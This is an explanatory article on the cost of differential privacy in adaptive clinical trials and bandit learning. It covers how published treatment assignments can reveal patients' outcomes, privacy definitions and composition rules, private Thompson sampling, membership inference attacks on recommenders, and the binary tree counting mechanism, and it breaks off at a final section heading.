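# The Cost of Protecting Individual Rewards in Adaptive Experiments and Online Learning

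## Adaptive experiments and how they expose participants' outcomes

In an adaptive experiment, the results of earlier participants help decide what later participants receive. A conventional randomised trial fixes the split in advance, for example with half the patients on each drug. An adaptive trial assigns more of the later patients to the drug that seems to be doing better. William R. Thompson proposed the idea for clinical trials in 1933, and online firms now use it to choose banners, adverts and product recommendations.

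Each choice in an adaptive experiment depends on earlier outcomes, so the choices reveal information about those outcomes. In medicine, the outcomes are often what participants would want to keep private. Differential privacy can protect participants by mathematically limiting how much any output can depend on one person's data. This protection means that some participants get a worse treatment, and that researchers need longer trials or get less precise estimates.

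### A trial with two treatments

A doctor has two treatments, A and B, for the same disease, and patients arrive one at a time. The doctor picks a treatment for each patient and records 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. Each treatment is called an arm, each patient takes up one round, and the recorded outcome is the reward, which can in general be any number between 0 and 1. The doctor never learns how a patient would have fared on the other treatment. Learning problems with this restricted feedback are called bandits, after the slot machine.

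Suppose A cures 80% of patients and B cures 60%, and the doctor knows neither figure. The gap of an arm is the distance between its mean reward and the best mean, so B has a gap of 0.2: every patient on B costs a fifth of a cure on average. Regret adds these losses up. With K arms and T rounds, and writing μ* for the best mean, Δₐ for the gap of arm a and Nₐ(T) for the number of rounds that went to arm a,

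Regret(T) = T·μ* − E[r₁ + … + r_T] = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)].

An even split of 100 patients puts 50 of them on B, and the regret is 50 × 0.2 = 10 cures.

A simple rule does better. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed it using two biased coins: pick the first coin at random, stay with it after heads, and switch after tails. In the trial, this means repeating the treatment after a cure and switching after a failure. Later statisticians named the rule "play-the-winner". With the cure rates above, a run on A lasts five patients on average and a run on B two and a half, so in the long run two thirds of patients receive A. Regret per 100 patients drops from 10 to about 6.7. Robbins found that, over all possible pairs of coins, the rule loses at most 0.172 per toss, against 0.5 for a rule that ignores results. He also showed that the loss per toss can shrink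 to zero if the experimenter tries both coins at a set of increasingly rare, pre-arranged tosses and otherwise tosses whichever coin has the better average so far.

The case for adapting is mostly ethical, since regret in a trial means people received a worse treatment. Wang and Pullman (2000) argue in *Play-the-winner rule and adaptive designs of clinical trials* that in desperate medical situations a conventional randomised design is ethically infeasible and an adaptive one is morally required.

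In trials that run until one treatment leads by a set number of successes, however, the allocation rule also affects the length of the trial. Sobel and Weiss (1969), in *Play-the-Winner Sampling for Selecting the Better of Two Binomial Populations*, show that when such a trial has to detect small differences, play-the-winner puts fewer patients on the poorer treatment than equal allocation does only if the two cure rates average more than three quarters. Steering patients away from the worse arm also leaves little data on that arm, so the trial estimates the difference between the treatments less precisely. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2024) focuses on this conflict.

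### Reading outcomes off the list of assignments

In an example from *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (Azize, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a doctor releases the sequence of medicines after a trial and keeps the patients' reactions secret. *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (Jourdan and Azize, 2025) describes a dose-finding trial whose report to the health authorities contains the protocol, the dose each patient received and the dose the physician finally recommends, but no patient outcomes.

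It makes no difference under the repeat-or-switch rule. Here are eight assignments and what a reader who knows the rule can work out from them.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (published) | A | A | A | B | B | A | A | B |
| Outcome (deduced) | cured | cured | failed | cured | failed | cured | failed | ? |

Patient 2 got the same treatment as patient 1, so the reader can infer that patient 1 recovered. Patient 4 got a different treatment from patient 3, so patient 3 did not recover. The reader can infer the outcomes of the first seven of the eight patients with certainty this way, but not that of patient 8, because there was no patient 9.

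Most real learners use more than the last result, which obscures the link between one outcome and the next choice but does not remove it. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury point out in *DP-NCB* that an observer may still infer a patient's response from changes in the choice of drug. Suppose a doctor always gives the treatment with the better record so far. A has cured 27 of 38 patients (71.1%) and B has cured 28 of 40 (70%), so the next patient gets A. If that patient recovers, A's cure rate rises to 71.8% and the following patient also gets A. If not, it falls to 69.2% and the following patient gets B. Anyone who has seen the tallies, such as a nurse on the ward, can infer the first patient's outcome from the second patient's prescription.

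Even an observer who sees only the sequence of arms can learn about the rewards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) introduces the "inverse bandit" problem, in which the observer uses this sequence to estimate each arm's mean reward. Ranking the arms is easy because a sensible learner chooses good arms more often. The paper shows that, for a natural class of learners, an observer who knows the best arm's mean can also estimate the other means from a single run. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) removes the need to know the learner's exact policy. An observer can reconstruct the learner's beliefs about the rewards, up to a constant, from estimates of how likely it is to pick each arm. These are averages over many participants, and an average over a thousand patients reveals little about any one of them. But a learner's running average changes after every patient, which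 can expose individual outcomes.

### Differential privacy

The nurse in the example above is the reason why privacy researchers are wary of any guarantee that assumes an ignorant observer. Differential privacy makes no such assumption. Call two lists of outcomes neighbours if they differ in one patient's entry. (What should count as one entry is a choice, and a consequential one.) A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring lists D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

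Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In the trial, D is the list of outcomes, and the output is the list of assignments, plus the recommended treatment if there is one. The outcomes are held fixed, so the probability comes only from the algorithm's random choices. A small ε forces the two probabilities close together. They can differ by a factor of at most 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and at most 2.72 at ε = 1. Repeat-or-switch does not satisfy the definition for any ε, because the assignment list in the table has probability one half if patient 3's treatment failed (the first pick is a coin flip) and probability zero if it succeeded, and no finite factor can bound that ratio.

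This is pure differential privacy. Approximate differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The allowance δ has to be very small. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, give the example of an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record. Changing one person's record changes the output only if that person is picked, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet it exposes someone every time. Their analysis shows that δ must be below about ε²/n for the guarantee to be meaningful. For a trial of 1,000 patients with ε = 0.1, that threshold is one in 100,000.

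The parameter ε limits how much an experiment's output can change an observer's beliefs about a participant. By Bayes' rule, the odds an observer gives to "this patient recovered" after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the output's probability if the patient recovered to its probability if the patient did not. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. An observer who starts at 50% (odds of 1) can therefore reach a probability of at most e^ε/(1+e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) applies the same calculation to a tracker that starts with a 20% belief about which customer segment a website visitor belongs to.

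| ε | Highest belief, starting from 20% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.8% | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 99.3% |

At ε = 5 the guarantee still exists on paper, but a participant would struggle to notice it.

The cap holds only for an observer who already knows the other patients' outcomes, or who thinks they have no bearing on this patient's. Any other observer can also learn about the patient by learning about the treatment. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises every smoker's premiums, including Alice's, whether or not she took part. No privacy method can prevent this and still let the study report anything useful. If a trial shows that A cures 80% of patients, everyone's estimate for a patient on A moves towards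 80%, which is the purpose of the trial. Differential privacy promises only that an observer reaches nearly the same conclusions about Alice whether or not the study includes her data.

Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for judging software vendors' claims about it.

### Adding noise, and adding up the losses

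The standard way to achieve ε-differential privacy for a number is to add random noise to it. Say 100 patients have taken A and 70 recovered. Changing one patient's outcome changes the total by at most 1, and this largest possible change is the total's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density (1/(2b))·e^(−|x|/b), with the scale b set to the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the doctor might publish 71.6 instead of 70. The noise has an average magnitude of 2, and its magnitude exceeds 6 about one time in twenty.

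This protects the patient because any published figure has a similar probability density whether the total is the true 70 or the neighbouring 69. The figure's distances from the two totals differ by at most 1, so with a noise scale of 2, the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/2), which is e^ε.

The noise has little effect here. With 100 patients, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points to A's estimated cure rate, compared with 4.6 points from chance alone. With only ten patients, the noise adds 28 points and chance 14, and the estimate is nearly useless. The error from noise shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, but the error from chance shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number, and this difference explains much of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

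Much of differential privacy's popularity comes from a few rules for reasoning about combined releases, which Azize and colleagues list in an appendix.

By the post-processing property of differential privacy, if M is ε-differentially private, so is f(M) for any function f that does not use the data again. A learner that picks treatments using only noisy totals therefore has the same privacy guarantee as those totals, however complex its selection rule.

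Under group privacy, if k entries change instead of one, the factor in the pure definition grows from e^ε to e^(kε). A family of four in a trial with ε = 0.5 has a weaker joint guarantee of ε = 2.

Under basic composition, algorithms with privacy parameters (ε₁, δ₁), …, (ε_k, δ_k) that all run on the same data are together (Σεᵢ, Σδᵢ)-differentially private. This holds even if the analyst chooses each algorithm after seeing the earlier results.

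By parallel composition, if algorithms work on separate parts of the data and each is (ε, δ)-differentially private, their combined output is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. The doctor can publish a noisy total for A and another for B with the same privacy guarantee as publishing just one total, because each patient's outcome enters only one of them.

Advanced composition: k runs of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm on the same data are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private for any δ′ above zero, where

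ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

Under advanced composition, the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of k, the number of releases. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives a total of 10, while advanced composition with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ gives about 1.8.

Composition is a problem for adaptive experiments. A doctor who updates the totals after every patient reuses the first patient's outcome in every later update, and a long trial has many updates.

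### Between ignoring outcomes and exposing them

Sarkar and colleagues note that a learner could achieve perfect privacy by ignoring the outcomes and giving everyone the same, publicly announced drug. The assignments would reveal nothing about the patients because they would not depend on them, but for the same reason the learner would learn nothing. Repeat-or-switch is at the opposite extreme, since each outcome determines the next assignment and can therefore be inferred from it.

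A softer version of the rule covers the cases in between. After a cure, the doctor repeats the treatment with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and otherwise switches; after a failure, the doctor switches with that probability and otherwise repeats. This is a form of randomised response, which survey researchers used long before differential privacy. Each outcome now changes the probabilities of only one random choice, by a factor of at most e^ε, so the published list of assignments is ε-differentially private. The long-run figures for cure rates of 80% and 60% are as follows.

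| ε | Chance of repeating after a cure | Share of patients on B | Regret per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.5% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 44.3% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 35.8% | 7.2 |
| no protection | 100% | 33.3% | 6.7 |

At ε = 1, an experiment keeps about a third of the benefit of adapting. At ε = 3 it keeps most of the benefit, but an observer who started at 50/50 on a patient's outcome can become 95% sure of it.

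Ponte and Ferecatu find a similar pattern in simulations based on a real experiment, in which a business school tested two versions of its MBA website with click rates of 32.4% and 29.5%. They protect the visitor's segment, but not the click, by showing a random version some of the time. At their strictest setting, ε = 0.05, the experiment does barely better than showing versions at random. Loosening the protection helps up to a point, but if the share of random displays stays constant, a very loose setting can do worse than a moderate one, because the learner experiments too little and can settle on the wrong version after early bad luck. The learner they start from already shows random versions some of the time to explore, so protection that requires no more randomness than that doesn't reduce performance further. Learners that explore without randomness don't have this advantage. The Gittins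 index, a classic bandit rule, picks each version by a fixed calculation, so Ponte and Ferecatu class it as not privacy preserving.

Another reason the softened rule learns poorly is that it uses only the last outcome, so all the noise falls on a single bit. A learner that pools a hundred outcomes and adds noise only to the total loses far less, as the Laplace example showed.

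## What exactly is protected, and from whom

The amount of noise needed depends on what it must hide and from whom. Azize and Basu (2023), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy for Bandits*, list four things that a definition of privacy for bandits must specify: the algorithm, its input, the pairs of inputs that count as neighbours, and its output.

The algorithm is the policy, the doctor's rule for choosing treatments. In round t it turns the history so far into a probability for each arm a, written π_t(a | a₁, r₁, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}). The rewards are the secret input, and the whole sequence of choices a₁, …, a_T is the public output. The guarantee holds against anyone who sees all or part of that sequence, including a group of patients who compare prescriptions and already know their own outcomes. It does not hold against the doctor, because in this central model patients trust the doctor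 with their true outcomes. In the local and shuffle models, patients randomise their outcomes first. The guarantee also covers one reward at a time, so a patient who returns for five rounds has weaker protection than one who comes once.

Recommender systems have the same structure. In an example from *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (2022), the recommended items are the choices and the clicks are the rewards.

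The privacy bound must hold for every possible list of rewards, however improbable, whereas regret is an average over rewards drawn from the arms' true distributions. A doctor who is sure that a drug works 80% of the time can use that belief to lower regret, but not to justify weaker protection.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

With two drugs, each patient has two potential outcomes, and the doctor sees only one. Should the secret input include the other? Azize and Basu give a name to each answer. Under View DP the input is the list of observed rewards r₁, …, r_T, and neighbouring lists differ in one entry. Under Table DP the input is a table with one row per patient and one column per arm, in which x_{t,a} is the reward patient t would give on arm a, and neighbouring tables differ in one row. The probability of a sequence of choices is

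View: V(a₁, …, a_T) = ∏ₜ π_t(a_t | a₁, r₁, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

Table: M(a₁, …, a_T) = ∏ₜ π_t(a_t | a₁, x_{1,a₁}, …, a_{t−1}, x_{t−1,a_{t−1}}).

The research note *Differential privacy for bandits and RL* makes two objections to the list. First, a patient has an interest in hiding her whole pattern of responses, but the list contains only one response. Second, the definition holds patient 4's entry fixed when patient 3's outcome changes, but in a real experiment that change may lead patient 4 to get a different drug and respond differently.

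Under pure privacy the objections do not matter, because Azize and Basu prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Table privacy implies View privacy because any list can be copied into every column of a table, so that each patient responds the same way to every drug. The policy then behaves identically on the list and the table, and neighbouring lists become neighbouring tables. For the converse, Azize and Basu fix one sequence of choices. Along that sequence the doctor reads one cell in each row, and those cells form a list under which the sequence has the same probability. Two tables that differ in one row give lists that differ in at most one entry, so the sequence's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Summing over sequences gives the same bound for any set of sequences.

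The addition fails when δ is greater than zero, because each sequence in the set depends on different cells and can use up its own δ. Suppose a trial has two patients. The doctor tosses a coin to choose drug A or B for patient 1, then gives patient 2 drug B. But if patient 1 recovered on A or did not recover on B, patient 2 has a 1 in 10 chance of getting A instead.

| Patient 1's potential outcomes | Chance of A then A | Chance of B then A | Chance that patient 2 gets A |
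|---|---|---|---|
| cured on both | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| cured on neither | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| cured on A only | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| cured on B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

View DP compares only the top two rows, and with ε = 0.2 this doctor satisfies it with δ = 0.05. Table DP also compares the bottom two rows, where the probability that patient 2 gets A falls from 10% to 0%, so δ has to be 0.10.

Azize and Basu give their own three-round example of a policy that meets View DP at ε = 0.95 and δ = 0.17 but needs ε = 0.98 to meet Table DP at the same δ. Their general conversion turns a View guarantee of (ε, δ) into a Table guarantee of (ε, K^T·δ). With K = 2 drugs and T = 20 patients, K^T is above a million, so a δ of one in a million becomes larger than 1 and the converted bound guarantees nothing. This may overstate the true loss, because Azize and Basu leave open what the best conversion is and whether any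 gap remains when δ is very small.

Most private learners avoid the problem because their proofs use composition. As *Differential privacy for bandits and RL* explains, the proof multiplies one probability per round, each conditioned on the same earlier choices. With those choices fixed, changing one patient changes only that patient's reward, so the guarantee extends to whole rows.

Patients can also refuse the drug they are offered. Azize and Basu's Interactive DP allows for this by letting the observer see the arm the policy recommends in each round and replace it with another. The policy then receives the patient's reward for the arm used. Whatever the observer's strategy, changing one patient's row must barely change the probabilities of the recommendations. One such strategy is never to replace an arm, so Interactive DP implies Table DP.

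Azize and colleagues study a definition of privacy in which the observer can react to the learner's choices as the experiment runs. They prove that, under pure privacy, reacting gives the observer no advantage. The reason is much the same as before. Once a sequence of choices is fixed, the observer's replies to it are fixed too, so the learner faces a single list.

### Thompson sampling as a test case

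Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, already chooses at random, so it might be private without any changes. The version with Gaussian priors keeps a bell curve for each treatment, centred on roughly its average reward, with variance 1/(n+1) after n patients have received it. For each patient, the doctor draws one number from each curve and gives the treatment with the highest draw. A treatment given to few patients has a wide curve, so it is still chosen sometimes, which is how the rule explores.

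Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, observe that each draw is an average plus Gaussian noise, a standard way to release a number privately. They measure the protection with Gaussian differential privacy (GDP). An algorithm is η-GDP if telling two neighbouring inputs apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or η. For Gaussian noise, η is the sensitivity, the most that one outcome can move the average, divided by the noise's standard deviation. After an arm has had n patients, its sensitivity is at most 1/(n+1) and its noise has standard deviation 1/√(n+1), so η is 1/√(n+1). That is about 0.71 or less once the arm has had at least one patient.

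The squares of the η values add up across rounds, so the total η after T rounds is √(T/2). For each total, the table gives the highest success rate the guarantee allows an observer who starts at 50/50 between two possible outcomes, and the δ that corresponds to ε = 1.

| Rounds | η | Highest success rate | δ at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 87% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 99.98% | 0.999 |

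So the paper's title is correct, and the rule keeps its usual regret bounds because nothing about it has changed, but after a hundred patients the guarantee excludes almost nothing. At T = 100,000 the formula gives an η of 224. (Ou and colleagues quote 316, which comes from a slightly looser bound that they prove for a modified version.)

These figures are upper bounds, and the real leakage may be far smaller. The worst case is a patient who is the only one ever to receive some drug. The doctor draws from that drug's curve in every round, and every draw depends on that patient's outcome. In practice, a curve that wide would soon produce a winning draw, and more patients would get the drug. For a drug given in every round, n grows, each round contributes less, and the same arithmetic gives an η of about 3.3 after 100,000 rounds. Ou and colleagues mention calculating the leakage for each run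 in this way as a possible improvement.

Two modifications improve the guarantee. The doctor can give every arm to b patients before starting, so that no average depends on one person, and can multiply the variance of the curves by c. Together these reduce η to √(T/(c(b+1))). The opening phase adds up to b patients' worth of regret per arm, and the bound on the remaining regret grows in proportion to c.

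To reach η = 1 over 100,000 rounds, c(b+1) has to equal 100,000. Ou and colleagues simulated five arms with success rates from 75% down to 25%. With b = 0, the noise was so large that the estimates did not settle, and with a very large b, the opening phase caused most of the regret. Intermediate values of b and c did best. For example, b = 999 and c = 100 would put 4,995 patients through the opening phase and lose about 1,250 successes there.

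A less wasteful approach is to stop reusing the same outcome. *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines Thompson sampling with upper confidence bound (UCB) rules, which pick the arm with the highest plausible mean, calculated as its average plus a margin that narrows as data accumulate. An arm's curve changes only when new data arrive, so fresh draws from an unchanged curve add privacy loss for little benefit. The paper's algorithm, DP-TS-UCB, allows φ draws from each curve and then reuses the highest. The highest of many draws lies well above the average, so it serves the same purpose as a UCB margin. The algorithm also computes each arm's average from separate batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more outcomes, and each outcome enters only one batch.

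Each outcome therefore affects at most φ draws instead of T, and η grows with √φ. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls both φ = √(2πe)·T^{(1−α)/2}·(ln T)^{(3−α)/2} and the variance of the curves, (ln T)^α/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, η grows as T^{(1−α)/4}. The constants matter a good deal, though, and including them for 100,000 rounds gives the following.

| α | η at T = 100,000 | Extra factor in the regret bound |
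|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

At α = 0 the algorithm has the better growth rate, but its guarantee is no better than that of unmodified Thompson sampling at this length and improves on it only in much longer experiments. At α = 1 the guarantee stays at 2.0 for any length, and an observer starting from 50/50 can be right at most 85% of the time. Hu and colleagues define neighbours as whole vectors of potential rewards, as in Table DP, while Ou and colleagues change a single observed reward. Both proofs use composition, so this difference causes no problem here.

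All of these guarantees cover the doctor's choices and not the probabilities behind them. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* shows why that matters. It studies close relatives of Thompson sampling in which the chance of picking arm a is a fixed increasing function v of (μ_a − κ)/σ_a, where μ_a is the learner's estimate for the arm, σ_a its uncertainty, and κ a constant that makes the chances add up to 1. An observer can calculate σ_a by counting how often the learner has picked each arm. Someone who also knows the exact chances q_a, the prior and the noise level can then recover the learner's estimated gap between the most-used arm and arm a:

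gap = v⁻¹(q_best)·σ_best − v⁻¹(q_a)·σ_a.

The assignment probabilities from two successive rounds reveal how far one patient's outcome moved the estimates, and so reveal the outcome. Publishing them is therefore unsafe when a doctor relies on random choices for privacy. It is safe when the doctor computes the probabilities from totals that already contain noise, because further computation on those totals doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee (the post-processing property).

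### Harm from a true finding

*Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) states that the output gives an observer no further information about a user, whatever side information the observer has. This overstates the guarantee, even for a tiny ε, as the smoking example showed. An adaptive trial adds to the problem because its assignment list records the drug each patient took.

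Suppose B cures only 20% of patients and the list shows that patient 12 got B. A reader who learns the cure rate lowers their estimate of patient 12's chance of recovery from, say, 50% to 20%, and an employer or insurer could act on that. Differential privacy limits only what the reader can learn beyond this about whether patient 12 recovered. At ε = 0.1, a reader who already knows the cure rate and the other patients' outcomes can move their estimate only from 20% to somewhere between 18.4% and 21.6%.

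How much an observer learns about the drugs depends on how much the doctor explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of an arm's mean made from the choices alone. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner picks that arm. A learner with very low regret gives a bad arm to only about ln T of T patients, so going from a thousand patients to a million reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.4.

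Confusing inference about the reward function with inference about one person's reward can make a privacy method look worse than it is. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash (2021) tried to reconstruct the reward function of FrozenLake, a small game in which the player crosses a grid of ice, from policies trained with differential privacy. Prakash concluded that current methods don't give the reward function enough privacy. But a reward function that is the same for every player is more like a drug's cure rate than one patient's outcome, and a guarantee about single outcomes is not meant to hide it. Keeping the function itself secret requires a definition of privacy that treats the whole function as the record.

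### Attacks that recover individual data

Researchers have also attacked individuals' data directly, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker can observe. *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Contextual Bandits* (2019) reports a test on a bandit that receives pictures of handwritten digits and picks one of ten labels, earning a reward of 1 for the right one. In this membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker has saved copies of the model and knows how often each label earns a reward on training pictures and on fresh ones. The attacker runs the model on a target picture and guesses that it was in the training data if the resulting reward is more common for the chosen label among training pictures than among fresh ones.

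The attacker's advantage, the share of training pictures it flagged minus the share of other pictures, was 1–2% early in training and soon fell below 0.75%. An advantage of 1% means, for example, flagging 51% of the training pictures and 50% of the others.

This result is only partly reassuring. The learner explores by picking a random arm some of the time, and the paper proves that one revealed choice is then private with ε = ln(K/γ), where K is the number of arms and γ is the exploration rate. With ten arms and a one-in-ten rate, ε is 4.6, which would permit an advantage of up to 98%. The attack's advantage was far smaller, but the attack was weak because it judged each saved model separately and ignored the sequence of actions and rewards. The paper suggests that an attack on the full sequence might do better.

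Recommender systems are easier to attack in one respect, because their recommendations depend on the user's own history. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021), the first study of its kind, assumes the attacker sees only the recommended items, with no confidence scores. The attacker learns to recognize members by training a "shadow" copy of the system, which requires knowing the algorithm and having a dataset from the same distribution. The attack in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) needs neither. It guesses that a user is a member if their recommendations look more like their own past choices than like generally popular items. The paper reports far better accuracy than the shadow methods, with few false alarms and much less computation.

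Even so, this attacker needs to know the user's history and see her recommendations. Joint differential privacy, a common guarantee for personalised choice, does not cover what the system shows the user herself, so it would not stop someone who can see her recommendations. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, adds that when attackers have to estimate the system's internal description of items from outside data, errors in those estimates can make their guesses unreliable.

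The most damaging results came from watching a system's public outputs change. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on the lists of related items that shops and media sites show to every visitor. The attacker needs no account, only some knowledge of what the target has already bought or read, for instance from public reviews. If an attacker knows five obscure books that someone has read, and a sixth book climbs the related lists of four of them in the same week, the attacker infers that this person has just added it. The attack works better with obscure books than with bestsellers because a single reader may be enough to change an obscure book's list, so people with unusual tastes are the most exposed.

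| System | What the attacker watched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch, a personalisation site | how strongly answers to pairs of questions go together | a third of test users' secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | lists of related books | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
| Simulated shop using Netflix film ratings | lists of related films | 4.5% of active users' transactions, at 90% accuracy |

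Accuracy on LibraryThing falls quickly as the attacker makes more guesses, and half of the 58 guesses are wrong. But Calandrino and colleagues carried out the attack passively, with no fake accounts and no access to individual records, on sites where each update of the lists combined hundreds or thousands of transactions.

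## Releasing a running total without exposing individuals

Most bandit rules need only two numbers per arm from a doctor's records, the total reward and the number of patients. The published assignments already show the number of patients, so only the total rewards need protection. By the post-processing property, it is enough to release a noisy total for each arm after every round, provided the whole series of releases is ε-differentially private.

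Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) posed this problem in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, using the example of a website where people entered their symptoms to find out whether they might have swine flu. Health authorities would want a running count of cases, but the count should not reveal any user's answer. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently studied the same problem in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* and extended their counter to lists of popular items, like those that Calandrino and colleagues attacked a year later. In the simplest version of the problem, the input is a stream of T rewards x₁, …, x_T, each 0 or 1, and the output is an estimate of x₁ + … + x_t after every round t.

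### Two simple methods

If the doctor adds fresh Laplace noise to every total, the noise needs a scale of T/ε, because the first patient's outcome is part of all T totals and basic composition leaves each release a privacy budget of only ε/T. With 1,000 patients and ε = 1, the noise has an average magnitude of 1,000, which is also the largest possible total. Under approximate privacy, advanced composition reduces the noise to the order of √T.

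The doctor could instead add noise of scale 1/ε to each reward once and sum the noisy rewards. The privacy loss for each reward is then ε, however many totals the doctor publishes. But each total includes the noise from every reward so far, which has a standard deviation of √(2t)/ε after t rounds. With ε = 1, that is about 45 after 1,000 rounds, while chance variation in the rewards themselves has a standard deviation of at most 16. Both grow with the square root of t, so a longer trial doesn't shrink the noise relative to chance variation, and the doctor loses the main advantage of pooling outcomes.

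Running totals can be released privately with noise below order √T because they overlap in a regular way. The totals after rounds 6 and 7, for example, share six rewards. *Differentially Private Online Learning* (Jain, Kothari and Thakurta, 2011) recalls an earlier result that gave some reason to think noise of order √T was unavoidable. Given about T sums over subsets of T private bits, each with an error below √T, an attacker can reconstruct a large fraction of the bits.

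### The binary tree mechanism

The binary tree mechanism uses this overlap. With eight rounds, the doctor keeps sums over blocks of one, two, four and eight consecutive rounds, 15 sums in all. Each reward enters exactly four sums, one for each block size. Reward 3, for example, enters the sums for round 3, rounds 3–4, rounds 1–4 and rounds 1–8. Changing one reward changes four sums by at most 1 each, so adding Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to every sum makes the 15 sums together ε-differentially private. The doctor draws the noise for a block once and reuses it whenever that block is part of a total.

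Each total is then a combination of a few noisy sums.

| Round | Blocks the doctor adds up | Standard deviation of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 5.7 |

The blocks come from writing the round number in binary. Seven is 4 + 2 + 1, so the total after round 7 needs blocks of four, two and one. In the eight-patient trial described earlier, patients 1, 2, 4 and 6 recovered and patients 3, 5 and 7 did not. The blocks therefore have 3 cures for patients 1–4, 1 for patients 5–6 and 0 for patient 7. If the noise added to these counts is 2.1, −5.0 and 1.3, the doctor publishes 5.1 − 4.0 + 1.3 = 2.4, while the true total is 4.

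The doctor can do all this as the trial runs, because every block is complete by the time it is used in a total. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) points out that the first reward enters only the sums that finish in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

This protects what the doctor publishes but not the doctor's files, which hold exact sums for the blocks in progress. The flu website's privacy statement allowed disclosure when the law required it, so Dwork and colleagues also wanted protection against a subpoena or a break-in. Their counter starts from a random number instead of zero, and someone who reads the computer's memory once, at any moment, still learns little about any one visitor. They proved that any counter protected against k such intrusions must have an error of at least √k.

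### How large the error is

With T rounds there are h = 1 + ⌊log₂ T⌋ block sizes, and each reward enters at most one block of each size. The noise on each block's sum therefore needs a scale of h/ε, which means a variance of 2h²/ε². Each running total is the sum of at most h of these noisy block sums, so its variance is at most 2h³/ε² and its standard deviation at most √2·h^1.5/ε.

That is the error in a single round. The largest error in any of the T rounds is bigger, because there are T chances for the draws to add up badly. Harrison and Leeman (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, show that its expected value is at most

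(2h/ε) · (ln(2T) + h·ln(4/3)).

Both terms in the brackets grow with log T, and so does h, so the worst error is of order (log T)²/ε. Dwork and colleagues had proved a weaker bound, of order (log T)^2.5.

The next table compares the three methods at ε = 1, giving the standard deviation of the noise in each method's worst round.

| Rounds | Fresh noise on every total | Noise on every reward | Binary tree |
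|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 4 | 9.8 |
| 1,024 | 1,448 | 45 | 49 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.5 million | 1,448 | 133 |

Over a million rounds, the tree does much better than adding noise to every reward, but it starts to do better only at about 1,200 rounds, whatever the value of ε. A clinical trial with a few hundred patients would do better without the tree.

Approximate privacy allows Gaussian noise, whose scale must be proportional to the square root of the summed squared changes. For the tree, that is √h instead of h. *Differentially Private Continual Release of Histograms and Related Queries* (2023) gives the variance of each sum as 2·ln(1.25/δ)·h/ε², and the worst error falls to the order of (log T)^1.5·√log(1/δ)/ε.

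### The proof that the tree is optimal

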